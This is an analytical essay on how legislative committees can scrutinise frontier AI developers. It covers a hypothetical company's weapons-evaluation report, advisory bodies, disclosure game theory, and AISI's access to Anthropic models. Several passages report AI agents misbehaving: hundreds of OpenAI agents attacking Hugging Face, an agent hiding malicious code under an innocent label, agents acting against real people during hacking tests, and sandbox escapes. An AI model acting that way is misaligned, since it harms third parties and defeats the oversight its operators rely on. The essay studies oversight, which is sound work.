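Suppose the committee obtains Larkfield's memo about rushed testing and the evaluation report that the memo criticises. The committee now has access, meaning its members may read the material. To scrutinise it, they must also understand it, notice what is missing and check it against a source that Larkfield does not control. The MEPs who had less than an hour with a blacked-out vaccine contract had access, but they could scrutinise very little.

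### Larkfield's evaluation report

Larkfield's two-page report covers a chatbot the company released on 20 April. Testers gave the model 40 tasks that someone making a biological weapon would have to solve, and it solved three. Larkfield's safety framework sets the danger threshold at ten, so managers approved the release. Every figure is true, and a committee would probably find the report reassuring unless it had technical advisers to suggest questions.

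| Subject | What the committee needs to ask |
|---|---|
| Model version | Did Larkfield test the model it released or an earlier version? Does it use a stronger one internally? |
| Effort | How many attempts did the model get at each task, and with what tools? How long did the testers spend? |
| Safeguards | Were the filters on? How many tasks did the model refuse? |
| Omissions | How many times did Larkfield run the test, and what were the other scores? |

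If Larkfield answers honestly, the committee will learn that the company tested the model on 2 March and then trained it for five more weeks, so the score is for a version that nobody uses any more. The question about internal models matters too, because a committee that asked only about released models would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI kept for internal research.

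Testers try hard to elicit a model's dangerous abilities, for instance by giving it tools or many attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. Larkfield allowed only one attempt. A criminal could keep trying, but would also need to recognise the right answer, which is hard in biology.

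Larkfield left its filters on, and the model refused 30 of the 40 tasks. It therefore solved three of the ten it attempted. At the same rate it would have solved 12 of the 40, above the threshold, though the refused tasks may have been harder. Testing with filters on is a fair test of what an ordinary customer could get from the chatbot, but it reveals much less about what someone who gets past the filters could get. In a December 2025 government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, DSIT acknowledged that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tried. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards for this reason, although that made the test more dangerous.

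Finally, Larkfield ran the whole test four more times with differently worded instructions. The model solved 5, 6, 9 and 12 tasks. The company treated these as trial runs and left out their scores.

There is no accepted method for the committee to check Larkfield's work against. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said in 2023 that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency. AISI was still preparing draft voluntary standards at the end of November 2026, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site.

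Committees do not always ask questions at this level of detail. In the September letter that the UK Parliament published, Onwurah asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers' tests before release were robust enough. A minister can answer that with a general assurance, which would be harder to do if asked how many attempts a model got at each task.

### Where legislators get technical help

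Few legislators could write those questions themselves. They can get help from several kinds of expert, who answer to different people.

| Source of help | Answers to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | The committee; in Congress, usually its chair or senior minority member | Few have ever tested a model |
| Specialist adviser | The committee that appoints her | Works part-time and may have ties to developers |
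| Parliamentary science office | The legislature as a whole, usually through a board | Explains subjects and rarely investigates a company |
| Audit office | The legislature | Has rights over government files, but few over developers' files |
| US Office of Technology Assessment (closed in 1995) | A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties | Could not run its own laboratories |
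| AISI | Ministers | The government decides what Parliament hears |

Committee staff know the correspondence, so they are the most likely to notice that Larkfield gave a different answer last year. For technical matters, a Commons committee can appoint a specialist adviser, usually an academic whom it pays by the day. In AI, it is hard to find one without a conflict of interest. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer or need a developer's permission to study its models, which gives them a reason to judge developers leniently.

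The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, neutral briefings for members of both Houses. It could explain elicitation to MPs, who could then apply the idea to every developer that appeared before them. It would not normally tell them whether Larkfield had done enough elicitation.

The head of Britain's National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons and, unlike select committees, has a legal right to government departments' documents. He could therefore examine how well AISI tests models and what it does with the results, without waiting for a minister to agree or for the House to vote. But he chooses his own investigations, and he examines whether the government spends money well, not whether its policy is right. The Government Accountability Office, which does similar work for Congress, has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019.

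Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it was tired of relying on the executive branch for technical advice. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who had seen classified material, wrote a study for OTA on President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide policy. When the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the study, OTA sent it to outside experts, who supported it, and then refused the request. A body that works for the president is unlikely to give a legislature advice like that.

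In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, partly to save money and partly because critics thought it slow. Its major studies often took more than a year. That pace would be far too slow for judging one AI model, but fast enough for working out what a good evaluation report should contain.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is by far the best equipped of these bodies to rerun Larkfield's test. It is also well funded for the field. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the American testing institute gets about $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. But AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, promised to update both Houses on its work himself. In June 2026 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's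 adviser on AI. Her second job probably helps AISI get heard in government, but it also makes AISI an awkward adviser for a committee that wants to know whether the prime minister's voluntary approach is working.

A committee could combine these sources. Its own adviser could write the questions for Larkfield, and the committee could publicly ask AISI to repeat the test with more attempts and the filters off. AISI might refuse, but it would then have to give a reason.

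### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

Legislators can also leave outsiders to read the material and then judge the outsiders' report. Hawley did this in September when he drew on METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. How far legislators can rely on that report depends partly on the terms the investigators agreed with OpenAI.

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong. METR took no payment, but OpenAI paid for the investigators' use of AI models in their analysis, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000 at normal prices.

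OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. Nearly all came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking that report was outside their remit. OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because METR knew what had been redacted, but readers cannot check it.

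According to Mother Jones, Casar wrote to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the same as publishing the logs, and that the investigators themselves could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

OpenAI held the power in this investigation because it let the investigators in, set the dates and could have refused the extra days. METR also needs developers' goodwill for its future work. One LessWrong reader argued that a report written on such terms should not be called independent.

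The investigators still reported findings that were unfavorable to OpenAI. They counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, where the public had previously assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They also contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the motive and published a list of what they had not examined. Investigators who wanted to please OpenAI would probably have left some of this out. Partial access for competent outsiders therefore produced more than Casar's letters did.

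His worry about errors is harder to dismiss. If a person needed two hours for each transcript, three people working eight hours a day would need 108 days to read them all. The investigators relied mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. According to a footnote that readers quoted, one AI analyst described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators caught both mistakes, but they could not have caught mistakes in transcripts that no person checked. They found no specific evidence that either analyst had intentionally played down the deception.

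Publishing the logs, as Casar wanted, would not have removed this problem, because a committee's staff would also have needed AI to read them. But it would have let other researchers repeat the analysis with other companies' models and compare the results.

The investigators also could not question the main model behind the attack, as Hawley complained. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model. That is a reasonable precaution after a break-in, though OpenAI could perhaps have restored the model for a supervised test.

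METR had asked for a more thorough investigation shortly after the breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported METR's view that independent researchers should ideally carry out such investigations, and that they should trace how a model's motives arose in training. The terms METR then accepted covered the agents' reasoning in July but excluded the earlier incidents in training. A committee that wanted to meet Casar's objection could choose the investigators and decide which months they examined, without employing any engineers.

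### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The Liaison Committee was less able to judge what it heard on 30 November, when Burnham read it parts of AISI's advice. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), from the institute's two directors, contained conclusions drawn from evidence that MPs mostly had not seen.

A committee could check some of the material. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Burnham's remarks drew on AISI's finding that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and was doubling in under five months by February. Over a year, the tasks become 2.8 times as long at the eight-month rate and 5.3 times as long at a five-month rate. The eight-month figure had been public since December 2025, so an MP could see that the trend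 had sped up. But both figures come from AISI, so comparing them tests only whether the institute is consistent. Outside researchers could provide a better check by running similar tests on models that anyone can use.

The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). MPs cannot prove that no such evidence exists, but one good study would refute the statement. A committee could therefore invite the developers to send their best study and have an adviser read it.

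The figures on automated research were much harder to check. According to Inc. Russia, AISI used data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. Under human supervision, Anthropic's AI, Claude, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. Each OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

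Many of these numbers were the developers' own estimates. Somebody at Anthropic had to decide what counted as a task and when Claude had done most of it. If staff began dividing their work into smaller tasks between February and August, the share could have risen without any improvement in the model. It is also unclear whether a developer would rather overestimate or underestimate, because a high figure impresses investors but alarms governments.

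MPs also could not tell how many of the newest models AISI had tested itself. Narayan had announced in the autumn that the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that he did not name all the models.

MPs had to take the main conclusion, that AI's abilities could outrun human control, largely on trust. The directors called themselves "highly uncertain", which is honest but could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance. MPs could usefully have asked how likely the directors thought this was, by when, and what evidence would change their minds. MPs cannot simply wait and see, because signs of AI improving itself without people may appear only after the process has begun, according to the letter reported in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

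Burnham also chose which passages to read aloud. Those that LBC reported include the directors' doubts, which is to his credit, but not the reasons progress might slow. Inc. Russia's summary gives several, including shortages of computing power and new training data. The government published the four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) that afternoon, so MPs could then read all of it. The institute released a technical primer on the same subject that day.

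Everyone on the Liaison Committee chairs another committee and can follow up through that committee. Onwurah, for example, could write to Anthropic to ask how it defined a research task in February and in August.

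## The argument that cooperation yields more information than compulsion

Onwurah could write to Anthropic about its definition of a research task because she had learned of the figure from AISI's letter. If nobody outside the company had heard of a problem, she could not have asked about it. Defenders of voluntary arrangements usually argue that companies will mention such problems to overseers who treat them well and hide them from overseers who threaten them.

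### Trust, cooperation and candour

A firm cooperates when it hands over information it could lawfully withhold. A committee trusts a firm if it believes the firm will be honest even when the firm could gain from deception and would probably get away with it. The firm may or may not trust the committee in return, for example to keep a document private. Candour means volunteering the facts that matter, including damaging ones that the question did not strictly cover.

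Suppose a committee asks Larkfield whether its chatbot passed the biological-weapons test, and Larkfield replies with the reassuring score from its evaluation report. The company has cooperated by replying voluntarily, and the reply is true, but it is not candid because it omits the trial run that crossed the danger threshold. Members who suspect the omission may stop trusting Larkfield, though it may keep answering their letters to avoid a summons. A subpoena for the scores of all five runs could get the missing score even if the company were hostile to the committee.

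Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, defines cooperation narrowly, as complying more fully than a selfish firm would if its regulator were determined to punish it. He treats trust as a long-run habit of cooperating, which needs no goodwill on either side. This view of trust suits a legislative committee, which can observe a company's habits but not its sincerity. The committee still can't tell from a prompt and courteous reply whether the company has been candid.

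### The premises

Proponents of gentle oversight argue that it yields more information because firms know things that overseers cannot think to ask about, and disclose less if overseers punish them for what they disclose. This conclusion follows only if firms will use their freedom to reveal the facts that matter, an assumption that people seldom state.

Firms do know more than their overseers. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for possible leaks and collected at least four million readings. No inspector could have known which readings to request. But a firm that knows more than its overseers also knows what it can safely leave out, so this is as much a reason for compulsion as for cooperation. A broad order can also cover documents that no outsider suspects exist.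 The state attorneys general, for example, told OpenAI to preserve all staff complaints about testing safeguards.

Danish aviation provides good evidence that punishment and exposure discourage reports. After a freedom of information request forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997, the number of reports fell to half its 1996 level, according to a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). In 2001, parliament barred officials from disclosing the reports and prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records that reports of flight incidents then rose by more than 75%, and that the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

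However, the same Danish law that stopped punishing people for what they reported also made it illegal not to report. Advocates of gentle treatment tend not to distinguish between these two kinds of punishment. The three changes came at once, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. The protection also covered individuals. A pilot mainly fears prosecution or losing her licence, while an AI developer may fear a lawsuit or a fall in its valuation, which a promise not to prosecute would not prevent.

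The premise that firms will reveal what matters has the least support. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began waiving the punitive part of a fine for any company that discovered a violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days, and corrected it within 60. By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed violations, and the agency presented this as a success.

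Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 of the volunteered violations with those the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the volunteered violations but only 17% of those the agency found. In one case, the telephone company GTE reported 511 violations, all failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The volunteered violations would also have carried smaller fines before any discount, which suggests that they were less serious.

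This is partly because the EPA's discount did not apply to repeated violations or to any that had caused or might cause serious harm, so companies had little reason to confess to the worst ones. A more generous policy might have led them to disclose more, but a legislature would find it awkward to promise leniency for a near-catastrophe. The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of how much a legislature learns. Larkfield could send a committee 50 reports of late paperwork without disclosing the flaw that its model passes on to every successor.

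### Scholz's enforcement game

Scholz asked why a selfish firm would cooperate with a regulator, and why the regulator would be lenient. He used a pollution example, partly based on two Californian cases. The firm chooses to comply or evade, and the agency chooses to be flexible or strict. The table shows the firm's yearly costs and the yearly cut in pollution.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
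|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, no matter what the agency does, and the agency gets 25 more tons of cuts by being strict, no matter what the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which leaves the firm with $3 million in costs and the agency with a 75-ton cut, though both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons.

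Repeated meetings can change this if the agency plays "tit for tat", which means being flexible at first and then copying the firm's last move. Let *w* be the present value to the firm of a dollar next year. Complying costs the firm $2 million every year, which has a present value of 2/(1 − *w*) million dollars. Evading costs $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each later year, which has a present value of 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*) million dollars. Complying is cheaper if *w* is above 0.5. Scholz estimated *w* at 0.8 for a typical industrial company, which makes the totals $10 million for complying and $13 million for evading.

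Tit for tat works only if the agency can see what the firm did last time, which is hard when the offence is hiding information. Scholz represents an agency's uncertainty as a longer wait between rounds. If the agency takes two years instead of one to learn what the firm did, *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and if it never finds out, the firm has every reason to cheat. The wait is very long for a committee that learns of Larkfield's omissions only when a newspaper reports them.

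### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) reached the same strategy from a different view of companies. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections of mines, nursing homes and drug companies. He concluded that managers sometimes care mainly about money and sometimes want to act responsibly. A regulator that starts with punishment insults responsible managers, and one that never punishes is easy for the others to exploit. Responsive regulation therefore starts with persuasion, becomes harsher if the firm does not comply, and eases off when it does.

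The book arranges penalties in a pyramid. In one example, the regulator tries persuasion, then a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally permanent loss of the licence. Most cases should end at the persuasion stage because firms can see what would follow. A regulator whose only penalty is drastic has less influence than it seems to, since firms know that using it for a minor offence would be politically impossible, as with closing a television station, for example.

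Ayres and Braithwaite also report that inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones got tips. At coal mines, safety directors would take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office considered too expensive to fix, and show where to find the files. But Ayres and Braithwaite argue that people have much less reason to inform for an agency that never punishes anyone, because informants partly hope to avoid punishment themselves. The tips came from employees who disagreed with their bosses, so they are better evidence for being approachable to staff than for being gentle with companies.

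A Commons committee is poorly equipped to escalate, with little beyond letters and invitations except a contempt power that the House hardly uses. Escalation can also backfire if people think it unfair. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that the success of tit-for-tat enforcement depends on the regulator's ability to align the law with the morals of the people it regulates. Engineers who already think it shameful to hide a sandbox escape may welcome a summons, but those who think the committee is ignorant may unite against it.

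### The danger of capture

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. Scholz's example shows how this can happen. The agency gains 25 tons by being strict. If it values industry's political support for leniency more than those 25 tons, it will be lenient whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade every year, even though their relations would look excellent to outsiders.

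Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture and corruption. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite co-wrote, found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly, and hired more inspectors from that industry. Conditions in frontier AI are similar, because there are only a handful of developers and a small pool of experts who move between them and government. Agencies traditionally rotate their inspectors to prevent corruption, but rotation also breaks up the long relationships that cooperation depends on.

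Their remedy is "tripartism", which gives an outside group, such as a trade union or an environmental charity, all the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations, and the same right to sue as the regulator. *Responsive Regulation*, a summary on Braithwaite's website, argues more bluntly that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. A legislative committee could be the third party in AISI's dealings with developers, but only if it could see AISI's files, which ministers control. Safety groups would need their own security rules to see the most dangerous material.

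Other critics would rather improve punishment than rely on cooperation. Rechtschaffen (2000), a scholar of environmental law, favours a system still based on deterrence, but with more help for firms that want to comply, more flexible penalties, and mandatory disclosure alongside enforcement. If his approach were applied to AI, Larkfield would have to report its sandbox escapes and would be offered technical help to prevent more.

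### When silence is bad news

In theory, a process that economists call "unravelling" can reveal developers' safety information without cooperation or compulsion. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and anyone can verify a published score. If all five stay silent, the public assumes that each has the average score of 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The average among the silent ones drops to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2 does. The public can then infer that the only developer still silent has the lowest score.

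In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the theory in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher guess. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should report it, and anyone who hears nothing should guess 1. In practice, players with low numbers often stayed silent and earned more by doing so, because their partners guessed too high.

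Players became more sceptical when the experimenters told them the true number after each round, or showed them how often people with each number had chosen to report it. Telling them only the average of the reported numbers made no difference. A committee could apply this by keeping a public record of the questions developers refused to answer and what later emerged about each one. If most refusals turned out to conceal bad results, members and journalists would have reason to suspect that the next one did too.

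Unravelling can also fail when everyone reasons well. A company can avoid having a bad score by not running the test. It may also stay silent because it fears a lawsuit, or because publishing a good score this year would make silence look suspicious next year. Unravelling also requires the public to know that the company has something to disclose. The public can easily see that a score on a standard test is missing, but if Larkfield says nothing about its memo, the public can't tell that the memo exists.

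A company may also not know what its audience wants to hear. Bond and Zeng (2018) found that this uncertainty gives firms a reason to keep quiet even when the audience is rational. A high score on a hacking test could impress Larkfield's investors and alarm a senator, so silence is the safer choice for a cautious company. In Bond and Zeng's model, firms disclose less when the rules require every disclosure to be entirely public. This is a good argument for closed sessions, where Larkfield knows who is listening.

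### A repeated disclosure game

A simple game shows when a good relationship is enough to make disclosure worthwhile. Suppose Larkfield learns one awkward fact every year. Good relations with a committee are worth *b* a year to the company, perhaps because members consult it on draft laws. Disclosing the fact costs *d*. If Larkfield withholds the fact, the committee discovers it with probability *p* and ends the relationship permanently. A dollar next year is worth δ dollars today.

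If Larkfield always discloses, it gains *b* − *d* a year, which has a total present value of (*b* − *d*)/(1 − δ). If it always withholds, it gains *b* this year and has a 1 − *p* chance of keeping the relationship into the next, so the total is *b*/(1 − δ + δ*p*). Disclosure pays when the total from disclosing is at least as large, which simplifies to:

*d*/*b* ≤ δ*p*/(1 − δ + δ*p*)

With δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, the limit is 0.18/0.28, or 0.64. Larkfield will disclose a fact if the harm to the company is no more than 64% of the value of a year's goodwill, and hide anything worse. If it cares less about the future and δ is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.17. A company seeking goodwill therefore discloses the least damaging facts first, which fits what the EPA received.

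Once relations have broken down and *b* is zero, only a penalty, *F*, can make Larkfield disclose. The penalty's effect depends on its size multiplied by the chance of discovery, *p*, as it does for lies in Lupia and McCubbins's model. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if *pF* is at least the cost of disclosure, *d*. At *p* = 0.2, the penalty must be at least five times that cost.

| Chance of discovery | Highest *d*/*b* if δ = 0.9 | Highest *d*/*b* if δ = 0.5 | Penalty needed if *b* = 0 |
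|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.05 | 20 × *d* |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 5 × *d* |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.33 | 2 × *d* |

Better detection helps in every column, so a committee that relies on goodwill needs inspectors and whistleblowers as much as one that relies on fines does.

Goodwill and penalties also work better together. A penalty *F* that applies whether or not relations are good reduces the net cost of disclosure from *d* to *d* − *pF*, so goodwill has to cover only the remainder. Suppose *b* is $10 million, *d* is $8 million, δ is 0.9 and *p* is 0.2. Goodwill covers about $6.4 million, so a penalty of about $8 million is enough to cover the rest. Without goodwill, the penalty would have to be $40 million. Both penalties are far above the maximum fines in Illinois.

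Good relations are most effective with companies that have little to hide. If Larkfield expected to have only one awkward fact ever, it would disclose it at a cost of up to 1.8 times *b*, because every later year of the relationship would be free of such costs. A company with bad news every year would disclose it only at a cost of up to 0.64 times *b*.

In this game, the committee never resumes relations with a firm it has caught deceiving it. Scholz warns that a permanent blacklist deters small deceptions but gives a firm already on it no reason to improve. But if the committee suspended relations for only one year after each discovery, the limit would fall from 0.64 to 0.15. The committee might do better to resume relations in return for a substantial concession, such as letting outside investigators read the logs, than simply after a set time.

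### What the game leaves out

Larkfield deals with many overseers, who affect both sides of its calculation. If three of them each have an independent 20% chance of discovering a withheld fact, and all share what they find, the combined chance is 49% and the limit rises to 0.81. Journalists may increase the chance of discovery further. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models them as monitors who tell users about developers' safety practices before users decide whether to adopt a product. But a committee that promises Larkfield leniency cannot bind California's attorney general, who could use the same disclosure in a lawsuit. That risk increases *d*, and the committee can do little about it.

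Competition also discourages disclosure. If Larkfield alone admits to ten sandbox escapes, customers may move to a competitor that had twenty and didn't report them. Requiring every developer to report removes most of this disadvantage, which is why an honest company might prefer compulsion. Competition can also make a company focus on the short term. A developer that expects the next two years to decide which firms survive will care little about good relations in the third. Scholz notes that firms close to bankruptcy care little about future rewards, and that cooperation can break down before an expected change arrives. Larkfield may likewise stop trying to maintain good relations with a friendly committee chair whom it expects to lose her seat.

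Staff who leak increase *p*, the chance of discovery. The game treats *p* as fixed, but Larkfield could lower it by tightening its contracts, letting fewer people see each memo, or no longer writing memos. If it cut *p* from 20% to 10%, the penalty needed after a breakdown would double to ten times *d*. Heavier penalties also give the company more reason to lower *p*. Fines for withholding information therefore work poorly without protection for employees and a duty to keep records.

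The game also assumes that Larkfield knows about its own failures. If its monitors catch 60% of them, it can report only that 60%, however candid it is. OpenAI's leaders could not have disclosed a message board they did not know about. Harsh treatment can worsen the problem, because a company that expects its findings to be used against it has a reason not to look for failures. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest lowering a fine to the extent that the regulator relied on the company's own audit to find the violation. An AI law could do the same for a developer whose own logs revealed an escape, while keeping the full penalty for one that had switched off its monitors.

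## What happened to the flow of information when relations broke down

In the disclosure game, a company that has lost an overseer's goodwill volunteers bad news only if a large enough penalty replaces that goodwill. Real breakdowns are harder to interpret because they often involve more than two parties, and the party that loses information may have had no part in the quarrel.

### AISI's loss and recovery of access

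On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. A US ban on foreign users, issued on 12 June, had already interrupted that access and led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide. The US lifted the ban later that month, according to TechCentral's *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash*.

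On 1 September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch.

Anthropic had a possible motive for punishing the AI Security Institute. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times on several models and found that an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of the runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency That Found Mythos 5* (2026) mentioned both the institute's findings and its exclusion from access to Mythos 5.1, but the article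 noted that Anthropic had given no reason for the exclusion and had not linked it to the findings.

Other evidence suggests that the US government was responsible. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne's committee in September that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that he added that AISI was "in daily conversation" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from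 UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the Politico story to Bloomberg.

The break was therefore between the American and British governments, while AISI and the two companies stayed on good terms. The Greek news site Enikos pointed out that the request forced the companies to choose between refusing AISI and displeasing the White House. When it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as soon as possible.

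Even between the governments, "lost trust" may be too strong a description. An American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems first and had the same policy for every new frontier model from an American company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Donald Trump's order of June 2026 already envisaged an exclusive preview for the US government before any other trusted partner. Britain may simply have had to wait for the US to finish. However, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so American officials either had finished with that model early or did not apply the policy to every model.

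While the break lasted, AISI could not use its own tests to warn ministers about Mythos 5.1, but Parliament learned more than usual about which models AISI had tested. In January Narayan had refused to tell MPs which companies had given AISI early access. In September, after the Financial Times revealed the gap in AISI's access and Byrne complained that AISI had been slow to arrange a meeting with his committee, de Zoete named one model that the institute had tested and one that it had not. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, was less forthcoming when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him in the Commons about the withheld model. He replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

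On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* described this as the White House reversing its ban in response to the minister's lobbying. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said ministers had spent several weeks talking to the US government and the developers, at a gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

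Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement was therefore weak evidence that the lost access had returned. Better evidence came in November, when Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) listed AISI among the outside groups that had tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Whether AISI ever tested Mythos 5.1 does not appear to be public.

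Diplomacy restored AISI's access but gave it no legal right to that access. Asked about this, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. At the end of November, 10 Downing Street was still only asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

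### Anthropic's testing with the US government during the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over limits on how the military could use the company's models. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products. This raised the question of whether other parts of the government would also stop learning about the models.

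At least some safety testing continued. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, was examining Mythos's hacking ability, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*. The article, a second-hand report, describes federal agencies as bypassing a Trump administration directive and reports that three congressional committees had held or requested briefings on Mythos within a week. That same week Anthropic's Jack Clark called the disagreement "a narrow contracting dispute" and promised to brief the government on Mythos and later models, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Talking to the Trump Administration About Its Next AI Model*.

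Anthropic also worked with intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Finley reported in June that the agencies were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own computers. This tests the government's systems rather than the model, so it might reveal little about whether Mythos would deceive its operators or help to make a weapon.

The dispute reduced some official access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had lost the use of Mythos 5 by late June. If the Pentagon's own label caused this, the department that ended the relationship lost some of its own access.

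The US government probably continued testing Anthropic's models into the autumn, although the only specific public evidence concerns April. The White House could hardly have insisted on reviewing every new frontier model before the British did unless it expected Anthropic to keep supplying them. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 names METR as an outside tester, and Help Net Security's list of testers for Mythos 5.2 includes no American government body.

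This may be partly because the government was divided. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon. On 3 September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Anthropic lost its legal challenge to the supply-chain risk label on 25 September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

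Anthropic had strong reasons to keep cooperating, so its example is weak evidence that cooperation survives a loss of trust. A company in a legal fight with one department needs good relations with the others, and refusing to let CAISI test a model would have helped the Pentagon portray Anthropic as a security risk. The episode shows that a firm may keep sharing information while it is under threat, but not that Anthropic would have shared anything that strengthened the case against it.

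### The Intelligence and Security Committee's detainee inquiry

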